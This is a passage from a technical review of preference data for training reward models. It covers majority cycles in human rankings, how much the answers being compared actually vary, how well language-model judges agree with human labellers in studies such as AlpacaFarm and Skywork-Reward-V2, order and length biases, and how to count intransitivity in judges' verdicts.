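All nine criteria had fewer cycles than random rankings would produce. The difference was significant for visual hierarchy, colour accuracy and both typography criteria. With only 80 prompts per criterion, the other five could be below chance by luck, but together the nine criteria had cycles on 84 of 720 prompts (11.7%), compared with about 152 expected by chance. The differences between criteria are less reliable. If the true rate were 12% for all of them, sampling error alone could produce observed rates from 5% to 19%.

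Zhu and colleagues use the cycle rate to distinguish between two explanations for the designers' modest agreement. If the designers share a weak preference order and each depart from it at random, majorities would tend to follow that order and cycles would be rarer than chance. If the designers instead belong to factions with incompatible tastes, Zhu and colleagues expect cycles to be more common than chance. No criterion had more cycles than chance, so they conclude that the designers share a weak order. They recommend training a single model on everyone's choices, with more weight on pairs where the designers agree.

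The low cycle rate is weaker evidence against factions than they suggest. If five designers split into two factions, each in full internal agreement, the larger faction wins every comparison and no cycle can appear. Three factions of two, two and one would raise the rate only if their rankings were rotations of one another, as in the three-voter example. If the factions' rankings were unrelated, the five designers would act like three random voters, who produce fewer cycles than five random voters do.

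Other results better support a shared order. The average τ is positive for every criterion, whereas two factions with opposite tastes would push it toward zero or below. In each group, one designer tended to disagree most with the others, which looks more like an outlier than a split into factions. With only five people in each group, neither result rules out factions that agree on some things and differ on others.

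Cycles would also be explained if the designers shared an order but departed from it at random. The designers split three to two on 47% of the pairs, so replacing one designer could reverse the majority on those pairs. Some of the cycles would probably disappear with a larger panel, as they do in the Luce model.

The data cannot show whether any individual designer had cyclic preferences, even though each designer compared every pair. Zhu and colleagues report no individual cycles in the released data. The designers' choices cover about 14,400 sets of three images, so mistakes on 1% of comparisons should have produced about 140 cycles. Their absence suggests that the designers did not make every choice independently. They saw all the images for a prompt in succession and continued until their ranking was settled, so they may have kept their answers consistent on purpose, or the collection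 process may have enforced consistency.

### When the answers are too alike

The answers people compare also limit how much disagreement a dataset can reveal. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied this while building Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries. They first surveyed 15,000 people, nationally representative of the same countries. For each everyday prompt, people picked a favourite from four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. One answer might emphasise religion and tradition, another reason and social change, and a third a balance of the two.

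People's choices varied widely within every country, but the answers of 21 language models to the same prompts varied much less. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned toward secular values and individual self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. Most preference datasets draw their candidate answers from models like these, usually two to four at a time. In 60% to 80% of cases, four answers from one model included none that expressed traditional values, or none that emphasised economic and physical security.

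An annotator who would prefer a religious answer to a prompt about grief cannot express that preference if all four answers are secular. High agreement in such a dataset may only mean that the answers didn't differ on the things people disagree about. The agreement and cycle rates of any preference dataset therefore describe people's preferences only among the answers they saw.

If three answers are nearly the same, annotators choose almost at random, and accidental cycles become as common as in a three-way tie. Real cycles that depend on conflicting values cannot appear, because the answers do not differ in those values. A dataset of similar answers could therefore contain many cycles but few stable ones, whether or not people's preferences are transitive.

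Near-copies of an answer can also change which answer a reward model ranks highest. Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their average win rate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a voting method called the Borda rule. Suppose 70% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 30% rank them B, C, A. There is no cycle, because 70% prefer A to each of the others, and A has the highest average win rate, 70% to B's 65%. Now add a second answer that is almost identical to C. B beats both versions of C every time, so its average rises to 77%, while A's stays at 70%. The reward model would now rank B first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

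Developers can avoid this reversal by replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, many do this before training, which in effect ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A would then win all of its contests, but the reward model would have no information about the 30% who disagreed.

Zhang and colleagues got more varied answers from a model by asking it to write four at once that represented diverse values, instead of sampling four separately. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60% on average, and the share with at least one emphasising security rose from 30% to 53%. They used this method for Community Alignment, a dataset in which at least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts. It is therefore much better suited than most datasets to measuring disagreement about a single prompt.

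But it cannot show majority cycles, because annotators chose only their favourite of the four answers. Someone who picks A says that A is better than B, C and D, but nothing about how those three compare. In any pair, each answer's number of wins is therefore the number of people who picked it as their favourite. If 50 people choose A, 30 choose B and 20 choose C, then A beats B by 50 to 30, B beats C by 30 to 20, and A beats C by 50 to 20. These results always follow a single order, and the Bradley-Terry model fits them perfectly whatever the annotators' full rankings are. Annotators would have to rank all four answers or compare every pair for a majority cycle to show up.

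## How closely language models reproduce human preference labels

A language-model judge can match people in three ways, and it can succeed at one and fail at another. It can choose the same answer as people on a given pair. Its labels can be as divided as people's on the same pairs. Training on its labels can also give the same result as training on human labels.

Suppose annotators again split 70 to 30, but now on every pair in a dataset. One simulator always gives the majority's choice. Another draws each label at random, with a 70% chance of choosing the majority's label.

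| Source of the label | Agrees with the majority | Agrees with a randomly chosen annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 70% | 58% |
| Simulator that follows the majority | 100% | 70% |
| Simulator that draws at random | 70% | 58% |

The simulator that draws at random behaves exactly like an annotator, but it has the lower agreement in both columns. The one that follows the majority agrees with annotators more often than they agree with each other, even though it never gives the minority label.

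The two sets of labels would also train different reward models. Bradley-Terry training on the random labels puts the two answers' scores 0.85 apart (the natural logarithm of 7/3). On the majority labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the scores as far apart as it can. Both reward models rank the answers in the same order, but the same penalty for drifting from the starting model would restrain a language model much less when it is trained against the second reward model.

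In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), experts and language models rated pairs of code snippets on a six-point scale. GPT-5's ratings had nearly the same overall distribution as the experts', except on commenting, but did not track the experts' decisions on particular pairs. Llama3-70B stayed close to the experts' average on particular pairs, but its overall distribution was skewed.

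Agreement rates also depend on what they are measured against. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a language model asked which of two arguments was more persuasive chose the same one as the human majority 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56% of the time. This comparison favors the model because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's. A closer comparison is the average share of annotators who sided with the majority, which was 65%, though this slightly favors people because each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

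### AlpacaFarm

In 2023, Dubois and colleagues tried to achieve all three kinds of match in one simulator, AlpacaFarm. Its judges are now several generations old, so its agreement rates are out of date. The design still matters because it compares simulated and human feedback from labelling through to the trained model.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on 10,000 example answers and had it write two answers to each of 10,000 other instructions. Crowd workers compared the answers, and so did 13 simulated annotators. Each simulated annotator was a prompt for an OpenAI model, with five for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003, an older model. The prompts contained guidelines and worked examples, and varied in the number of examples, the layout and how many pairs the model judged at once. Two of the GPT-4 prompts also told the model to prefer long or short answers.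 The researchers showed the two answers in random order and sampled the models' verdicts with some randomness.

People also contradict themselves, so Dubois and colleagues reversed 25% of the simulated labels at random for training. They did this by replacing half of the labels with coin flips, which reverses a quarter of them and halves the cost. An annotator who had fixed opinions but gave the opposite answer 25% of the time would change 37.5% of their answers when asked again, slightly more than the 32% in the retest of ten people described earlier.

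#### Agreement with people

Without the added noise, the pool agreed with the majority of three crowd workers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowd worker and 68% for one GPT-4 prompt. By arithmetic, reversing a quarter of the labels lowers the pool's agreement to about 58%. Dubois and colleagues do not consider the noisy pool less faithful, because random reversals leave the more likely choice on each pair unchanged.

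As with InstructGPT's contractors, screening probably raised the agreement. The 16 people Dubois and colleagues hired from 34 candidates all agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time. The team later dropped one worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, which made the remaining workers' labels more like GPT-4's.

Dubois and colleagues also compared majority votes, which removes some of the noise from both the simulated and human labels. The majority of four simulated annotators differed from the majority of four people on 33% to 38% of pairs, depending on the simulator. These figures overstate the gap between simulators and people, because a second panel of four people would not always match the first either. If all pairs are equally hard, a worker who agrees with the majority of three others 66% of the time has an error rate of about 26%, and two panels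 of four such workers would differ on about 28% of pairs.

#### Ranking training methods

The main test was whether the simulator ranks training methods in the same order as people. The researchers trained models on simulated labels and had the simulated annotators evaluate them. They also trained models with the same methods on human labels and had people evaluate those. Each model's score was how often its answers beat Davinci003's.

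| System | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 sampling | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration, fine-tuning on best-of-n answers | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 example answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 example answers (the starting model) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
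| Binary FeedME, fine-tuning on the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The rank correlation between simulated and human feedback across these ten systems was 0.98, where 1 would mean the same order. Four of the ten were existing models that the researchers did not train, and without them the correlation was 0.94. Two more learned only from example answers, not from preference labels. Simulated and human feedback ranked the remaining four, which learned from comparisons, in the same order. Researchers need this order to choose between methods, but four methods is a small sample.

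Win rates differed between simulated and human feedback. PPO lost to Davinci003 in the simulator but beat it when people judged. The best settings also differed, and the researchers chose a drift penalty (β) of 0.02 for PPO with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones.

#### Overoptimisation and label noise

Dubois and colleagues optimised increasingly hard against each reward model, using more PPO steps or more samples in best-of-n. With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell, the usual pattern of overoptimisation. The noisy pool of 13 simulated annotators produced the same pattern, but with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate kept rising. A researcher who used only that prompt would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer than it can. They would also have found best-of-1024 much better than PPO, which the human results contradict.

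The researchers removed each ingredient in turn and repeated the best-of-n experiment to see which mattered. Without label noise, the win rate kept rising for both the single prompt and the pool. Noise alone seemed to make it fall, and the fall was strongest when they combined noise with the 13 annotators. When they compared reversal rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, overoptimisation first appeared at 25% and was worse at 35%.

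AlpacaFarm uses a 25% noise rate because it was the lowest rate tried that produced overoptimisation, so its match with human data on overoptimisation is partly a result of that choice. Its simulated labels vary only roughly as much as human labels do. One crowd worker's label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, while the figure was 26% for the simulated pool without noise, 43% with noise and 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt.

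Overoptimisation can occur without label noise, as Gao and colleagues found using labels from a gold reward model. In AlpacaFarm, noise may lead to overoptimisation simply because it makes the data less informative. Reversing a quarter of labels turns a 70% preference into a 60% one, so a researcher needs about four times as many labels to measure a close preference equally well. A much smaller set of clean labels might have produced the same overoptimisation.

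Randomly reversing labels also simulates only annotator error, not a minority of annotators with different preferences or a single annotator whose preferences form a cycle.

#### Using simulated labels directly

Training on labels from the noisy pool, the more realistic simulator, produced a worse model than training on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. In human comparisons against Davinci003, the model trained with PPO on the noisy pool's labels won 43% of the time, about the same as the starting model's 44%. PPO on the single GPT-4 prompt's labels won 50%, and PPO on human labels won 55%. Dubois and colleagues conclude that a developer should use noisy simulated annotators to compare methods, but a consistent judge to train a model for release.

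### Recent measurements

Language models now agree with one another more than people do. In *TaP* (2025), Jin, Shen and colleagues had three PhD students and six models, including GPT-4, judge 300 pairs of answers to Chinese prompts. The students could declare ties. Each model scored every pair twice, once with the answers in each order, and the researchers averaged the scores.

| Who is compared | Range of agreement | Average |
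|---|---|---|
| Two students | 77–80% | 78% |
| A student and a model | 74–90% | 83% |
| Two models | 90–96% | 93% |

Two of the three students agreed with every model more often than with either of the other students.

Agreement with people also depends on how researchers question the model. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, tested ten models on human comparisons of summaries, helpful answers and harmless answers. When they asked a model to choose between two answers, it matched the human label 51% to 74% of the time. When they asked for a separate score for each answer and compared the scores, the result matched 61% to 82% of the time. Every model did better with scores on every dataset the researchers could test. GPT-4's agreement on harmlessness, for example, rose from 56% to 79%. A low agreement rate may therefore reflect the question format as much as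 the model's judgment.

### Labels from models, people and both

Agreement rates do not show which labels train a better reward model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared labels directly. They started with a reward model trained on a small, carefully checked dataset and added comparisons from public sources, filtered in different ways. They measured quality as the average score on several reward-model benchmarks.

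Filtering with a group of language models raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering with human annotators raised it by 2.3 points. A combined method showed the models similar comparisons that people had already labelled before asking them to judge a new one. This added 0.9 points over the models' unaided labels.

The advantage of human labels came mostly from the help the annotators received. In a second experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, from 71.0 to 71.4. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had model-written notes on what a good answer to that prompt needed. It reached 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and language models and followed detailed rules for checking facts and code. The three groups of comparisons differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone relabelled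 them, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators is within the margin of error.

The experiment shows that careful labels are better than quick ones, but the most careful labels came from people working with models, so it does not show that unaided human labels are better than model labels. The benchmarks also include questions with correct answers, such as mathematics and code, where checking helps most.

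### Cleaner measurements or narrower judgments

When models agree with each other more than people do, they may be measuring the same judgment as people with less error, or they may be making a narrower judgment that leaves out real disagreement. Developers would lose something by replacing human annotators with models only in the second case.

The agreement rates that Jin and colleagues found allow a rough test of whether models make the same judgments as students with fewer errors. Suppose every pair has one right label and all errors are independent. Two students who agree 78% of the time then each err on about 12% of pairs, and two models that agree 93% of the time each err on about 4%. A student and a model should therefore agree 85% of the time, which is close to the actual figure of 83%. But the answers being compared came from 65 models of very different sizes, so many pairs probably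 had a clear winner.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) argues that language-model judges tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of nine provides about as much evidence as two independent votes. If so, high agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right.

The best support for cleaner measurement comes from text classification. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text concerns taxes. The three authors, all PhD students, and 13 models labelled 100 texts per study using the same written instructions. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their agreement with each other beyond chance was 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect. All but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with the students. On the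 other seven tasks, the students' agreement with each other fell to 0.28, and the models' agreement with them fell to between 0.29 and 0.44.

The models also disagreed on the same texts as the students. On the more reliable tasks, a model matched a student's label 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, and 66% when they did not. In a separate test, 165 crowd workers were also more divided on the texts that divided the students, but they agreed with the students much less than the models did. When the researchers rewrote one vague set of instructions, agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed with the students more.

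Here, unclear instructions caused much of the disagreement, and models handled them about as well as attentive people did. But written rules defined the right label. Annotators choosing the better of two poems have no such rules and may disagree because they want different things.

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, studied a more subjective judgment, peer review. They compared about 27,000 human reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference with the same number by GPT-4o and by Llama 3.1 70b. Each review rated soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. The researchers found the function that best predicted the overall score from the three ratings, requiring only that a higher rating never lower the prediction. They then measured how far the actual scores were from the predictions.

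| Reviewer | Average squared error | Average squared distance from the human function |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.251 | n/a |
| GPT-4o | 0.321 | 0.971 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 1.139 | 5.157 |

GPT-4o was about four times as consistent as people by this measure, but its typical overall score, given the same three ratings, was about one point away from theirs. Llama was about as inconsistent as people, but its typical score was more than two points away from theirs. A researcher who checked only whether a simulator was as inconsistent as people would have preferred Llama.

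GPT-4o's consistency is partly a result of how it was compared with humans. The human reviews came from many people with different standards, so the human error includes disagreement between reviewers as well as each reviewer's own inconsistency. GPT-4o also used a narrower range of ratings, which leaves less variation to explain.

A language-model judge's consistency is a poor guide to its accuracy, even when people agree with one another. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores of nine human annotators had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so noise in the human scores could not explain much of the gap between them and the scores from two language-model judges.

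*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a narrower judgment, about where to place an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. The study inserted the same advertisement at one of four places and asked people which version they preferred. People liked an unlabelled advertisement best late in the answer and one labelled "sponsored" best after the answer. All eight leading models tested also preferred the labelled advertisement after the answer, but seven of them, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the unlabelled one there too.

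The researchers converted the choices into preference shares for the four positions, which add up to 1. People gave the end position a share of 0.28 without the label and 0.36 with it, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave it 0.69 and 0.85. Noise in the human choices can't explain the gap, because the human shares barely changed when the researchers computed them separately from two random halves of the data. If the models had the same preferences as people but chose with less noise, the human average would have matched theirs.

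A majority vote of the eight models predicted individual human choices less accurately than Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model the researchers trained on human comparisons from the same task. The best single judge matched people's choice among A, B and a tie about half the time, while Qwen3-8B matched it 51% of the time with the label and 56% without it. Some of the human preference was therefore predictable, but the leading models did not predict it.

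Models may therefore substitute well for human labelers where clear rules define the better answer, and less well where preferences depend on taste or circumstances. Replacing a group of people with a single model judge also removes the differences between people that could produce a majority cycle.

### Order and length biases

If human errors are random, they average out as a developer collects more labels, but many errors by language-model judges go in the same direction, so collecting more labels from the same judge doesn't remove them.

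Answer order is the simplest example. Ai and colleagues showed each pair to the eight judges twice, with the answers swapped the second time. A consistent judge should reverse its A or B label, or call a tie both times. The most stable judge failed to do this 24% of the time, and the average failure rate was 31%. The ten people in the earlier retest changed their answers about as often, but the cause is different. A judge can give the same biased verdict every time it sees the same order, so repeating the question without swapping the answers may not reveal the problem.

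Position bias can distort a comparison between two models. Suppose the models are equally good, and a judge picks the first answer on 20% of pairs regardless of content. If one model's answers always come first, it wins 60% of the time. Random ordering, which Dubois and colleagues used, brings the win rate back to 50%, but a fifth of the labels are still effectively random. Showing both orders and averaging the scores, as Jin and colleagues did, reduces the problem but requires twice as many judgments.

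Length bias is harder to deal with because people also favour longer answers. In AlpacaFarm, people chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%, though they may not have chosen it in the same pairs. People chose answers with lists 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the simulated annotators.

Training amplifies either preference. Answers from AlpacaFarm's starting model averaged 278 characters, and best-of-16 sampling raised the average to 570. In the experiments by He and colleagues, models trained on a language model's choices between helpful answers wrote answers averaging about 650 characters. Those trained on its scores for single answers averaged between 185 and 502, although the training algorithms also differed.

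Dubois and colleagues also found that simulated annotators favour answers written by the model doing the judging. Randomising the order of the answers does not remove this bias, and people have no equivalent. It could affect UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored answers from a pool that included its own. It could also affect Jin and colleagues' dataset, where every prompt has a GPT-4 answer and the final labels come from GPT-4 alone.

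## Cycles in the judgments of language models

Language-model judges can produce cycles, as people can. Cycles are easier to measure in language models than in people, because a researcher can have the same model compare every pair of answers to a prompt at little cost. Published rates of cycles range from 0% to nearly 30%, largely because researchers count different things.

### How researchers count cycles

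If a judge compares every pair among n answers and never declares a tie, the number of cycles depends only on how many comparisons each answer won. Pokharel and colleagues use a formula that goes back to Kendall and Smith:

cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

Here s is the number of comparisons an answer won, and the sum runs over all the answers. The first term is the number of triples. A transitive triple has exactly one answer that beats the other two, and a cycle has none, so the second term counts the transitive triples. If four answers win 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, two of the four triples are transitive and the other two are cycles.

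When judges can declare ties, some triples break transitivity without forming a cycle, as when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. Some researchers count these violations together with cycles. *TrustJudge* (2025) measures the share of sets of k answers that contain a violation, and this share depends on k.

Counting cycles also ignores how strong each preference is. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore add a soft measure. They take the judge's preference for A over B as a probability, computed from how likely the judge is to name A rather than B as the better answer. For each pair in a triple, they then work out what Bradley-Terry would predict from the other two pairs:

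predicted L(A, B) = L(A, C) − L(B, C)

L is the log-odds, as before. The soft measure converts each prediction back to a probability, takes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted and observed probabilities, and averages it over the three pairs. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. In the earlier example with win rates of 60%, 60% and 55%, there is no cycle, but the soft measure is above zero.

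The soft measure can also pick up position bias, because Xu and colleagues define it as a comparison with Bradley-Terry made before any averaging over the two orders of the answers. Suppose a judge gives a 95% preference to whichever answer comes first, and A comes before B and C, and B before C. From the two comparisons with C, the Bradley-Terry prediction for A over B is 50%. The observed preference is 95%, and the gap comes entirely from the order of the answers.

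### GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo

Xu and colleagues tested two judges from 2023 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions with stored answers from many models. They chose sets of three models and had each judge compare the models' answers to each instruction. They showed the judge each pair twice in each order, averaged the four preferences, and treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

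The table shows how often the three judgments on an instruction violated transitivity. Almost all the violations that remain without the tie rule are cycles, because an average of exactly 50% is rare.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three far apart in quality | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
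| One strong, two weaker and close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Two close, one much weaker | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All three close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Cycles appeared on fewer than 3% of instructions for either judge, so the intransitivity rates of 4% to 8% for GPT-4-Turbo and 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo consist mostly of near-ties. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest when all three models were close in quality, whichever way Xu and colleagues counted.

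Position bias was part of the cause of these cycles. When the three models were close, swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-4-Turbo's choice on about 40% of pairs. Only one of the 217 instructions where order affected none of the three choices had a cycle (0.5%), compared with 22 of the other 588 (3.7%). Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause, because some violations occur even where order makes no difference. One instruction is weak evidence for this. The best support is that five violations occurred among 268 order-independent instructions in a variant where the judge wrote out its reasoning and followed a checklist.

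A poor judge can produce few cycles, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did. The order of the answers affected at least one of its choices on more than 96% of instructions. Averaging the two orders left most of its preferences near 50%, which explains the many violations involving ties. Xu and colleagues suggest that the small remaining preferences came from fixed biases, such as favouring longer answers. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle.

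Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions for every pair of 20 models and found no cycles among the 1,140 triples. When they instead used one judgment per pair and instruction, with the two responses in random order, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

### Newer judges

Newer judges still produce cycles, but the rates depend heavily on the method. On long answers to questions, Jahan and colleagues found cycles in 4.7% of the triples they tested for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. They treat a triple as untestable if one answer has already beaten both others, because no cycle is then possible. If they left such triples out of the total, the rates overstate how common cycles are. After two comparisons that share an answer, a cycle is possible only if that answer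 won one and lost the other. For a judge with few cycles, this happens only about a third of the time, so GPT-4o's 4.7% could be as little as 1.6% of all triples.

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu et al.) measured the share of prompts with at least one cycle among four answers. The rate was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. It also changed with the wording of the judge's instructions. Qwen3-32B had cycles on 6.7% of prompts when told to look for a clear winner and on 2.3% when told to declare a tie if in doubt. The second instruction also lowered its accuracy from 85.7% to 76.8%. A tie cannot be part of a cycle, so a judge can reduce its cycle rate by declaring more ties.

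*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) reports the lowest rates, with no cycles from any of its six small judges, which included GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. The judges compared school texts for readability and student essays for quality. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and if its verdict changed, the pair counted as a tie. The reported percentages are consistent with about 240 triples for the school texts and 225 for the essays, so a cycle rate below about 1% could have gone unnoticed for any one judge.

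Violations with two ties and one win made up 3.6% to 29.3% of triples. Such answers can come from transitive preferences, as with the crowd workers who judged search results. Gemma-3-4B, the judge with the most violations, changed its verdict on 78% of the readability pairs when the order of the texts changed. Its overall ranking of those texts still matched the human ranking about as well as GPT-5.4-nano's did (rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.69).

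### How the rate grows with the number of answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, looked for cycles of any length in a larger set of answers. They sampled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to 100 prompts and used Qwen3-14B as the judge. Each prompt had its own checklist of requirements. In one condition, the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single preference on a five-point scale. In the other, it gave a separate preference for each item. With enough answers, both conditions often produced cycles, but judging one item at a time produced fewer.

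The effect of splitting the checklist fits the idea that cycles come from switching criteria. Ties may also play a part, because two answers are more likely to tie on a single requirement, such as using a friendly tone, than on overall quality. Some cycles remained on single items, so switching between checklist items cannot explain all of them.

Chance also produces more cycles as answers are added. For a judge that follows a fixed ranking and gets 3% of comparisons wrong at random, the figures are:

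| Answers per prompt | Chance of at least one cycle |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 8 | 47% |
| 10 | 66% |

A judge with cycles on two thirds of prompts can therefore be just as reliable as one with cycles on 3%. Frequent cycles among many answers, as Zhang and colleagues found, are not by themselves evidence of intransitive preferences.

### Comparing the rates with chance

By the same calculation, little error would be needed to explain the measured rates. The table assumes that the judge has a fixed ranking, makes independent errors and is equally likely to err on every pair. The ranges for the judges that Jahan and colleagues tested cover both ways of counting untestable triples.

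| Judge | Measured rate | Error rate that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, three close models | 2.9% of triples | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% of tested triples | 2–5% |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% of tested triples | 5–14% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% of tested triples | 6–19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.0% of prompts with four answers | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% of prompts with four answers | 3% |

Judges are often less consistent than this. Most of the judges that Brocai and Becker tested changed between 16% and 27% of their verdicts when the order changed. If those changes came from independent errors, the error rate would be between 9% and 16%, and cycles would be more common than most of the studies found.

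Cycles are rarer than a judge's average error rate would suggest because judges make most of their errors on close pairs. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and a judge is wrong 30% of the time when comparing A with B, which are nearly equal, but only 3% of the time when comparing either with C. Reversing A and B usually gives the consistent ranking B, A, C. This judge would produce cycles in 2.9% of triples, compared with 10.6% if it had its average error rate of 12% on every pair.

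Random error can therefore account for all of these rates. GPT-4-Turbo's cycles also clustered on instructions where the order mattered, which supports this explanation. Judges may still have some intransitive preferences, since a few stable cycles could be hidden among the accidental ones. None of these studies reports how often the same cycle recurs when the judge compares the same answers again.

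### Whether to remove cycles or keep them

Liu and colleagues filter out cycles before training, in four steps:

1. The judge compares every pair of answers to a prompt.
2. The method puts the answers in order, mainly by wins minus losses.
3. It discards every comparison that contradicts this order.
4. Each answer's reward is its wins minus its losses in the comparisons that remain.

They support the method with simulations of 8 to 12 answers, in which 85% of the discarded comparisons were errors, compared with 20% of all comparisons. But each simulated judge had a true ranking and made random errors, so cycles could only come from errors. The simulations therefore show that the method finds errors when errors cause the cycles, but they don't show that errors cause the cycles in real judgments.

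Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B with rewards from a language-model judge, five times for each method. The model scored 52.9% on the benchmark Arena-Hard with filtering, which discards one comparison from each cycle, and 51.6% when the reward was the share of comparisons won. Scores varied by about one point between runs, so the gain is about twice its standard error. Fitting the rewards by least squares, the method Jiang and colleagues use to separate the score part from the cyclic part, gave 52.5%, too close to tell apart from filtering. Reversing a comparison in each cycle instead of discarding one gave 51.0%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as confirmation that cycles come from random uncertainty, but the gap between 51.0% and 51.6% is also within the noise.

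In a cycle of three answers, the method cannot identify which comparison was wrong, because each answer has one win and one loss. Discarding one comparison gives the answers rewards of 1, 0 and −1 in an arbitrary order, whereas scoring them by the share of comparisons won would rate them equally. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory works best with at least eight answers, and that filtering may remove valid preferences.

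Zhang and colleagues argue instead that training should allow for cycles, whatever causes them. If every answer loses to some other answer, training has no best answer to aim for. Game-theoretic methods therefore look for a mixture of answers that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. For a single cycle of three answers, that means giving each one a third of the time.

If the cycle came from one mistake, filtering and the mixture have the same average result, since each gives the truly best answer a third of the time. If the cycle is real, the mixture is the better choice, because filtering produces a ranking that doesn't exist in the preferences. Repeating the comparisons with the order of the answers swapped would help show which case applies.

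### Whether judges and people have the same cycles

Synthetic preference data can have the same cycle rate as human data without having the same cycles. If 5% of triples are cycles for people and 5% are cycles for a judge, but the two are unrelated, only 0.25% of triples are cycles for both. A reward model that uses the judge's labels would be trained on contradictory preferences for some triples that people order clearly, and on a clear order for most triples where people's preferences are cyclic.

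No published study seems to compare human and judge cycles triple by triple. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) make the closest comparison on the same choices in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. They gave ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 five sets of gambles from experiments on people, including three based on Tversky's. Each model chose between each pair 20 times, ten in each order, for each of six ways of writing the prizes and probabilities.

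The study tested each model for weak stochastic transitivity and for the triangle inequality, which a mixture of transitive rankings must satisfy. Only 11 of the 600 tests gave substantial evidence of a violation, and 10 of those were for the triangle inequality. All 11 came from model versions fine-tuned for chat or instructions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. In the later experiments with Tversky's gambles, between a fifth and a quarter of people failed each condition.

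The difference doesn't necessarily mean that the models had more stable preferences. A model that always picked the first gamble would choose each one exactly half the time across both orders and pass both tests. The wording also mattered, since six of the violations occurred when the researchers wrote probabilities as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign. A study of intransitive choice that used these Llama models to simulate participants would probably miss most of the violations that people show.

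Brocai and Becker compared judges with human ratings of the same texts, but they compared overall rankings rather than cycles. Testing directly whether a judge reproduces people's intransitive preferences would require both to make the same comparisons repeatedly. Their cycles would probably overlap somewhat even without shared preferences, because close pairs are hard for both and so lead to accidental cycles on the same triples. The direction of the cycles would help distinguish accidental overlap from shared preferences. A cycle among three answers can run in only two directions, so unrelated cycles on the same triple would match about half the time. If the judge shared people's intransitive preferences, its cycles would match theirs much more often.

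## Labels computed from a known reward

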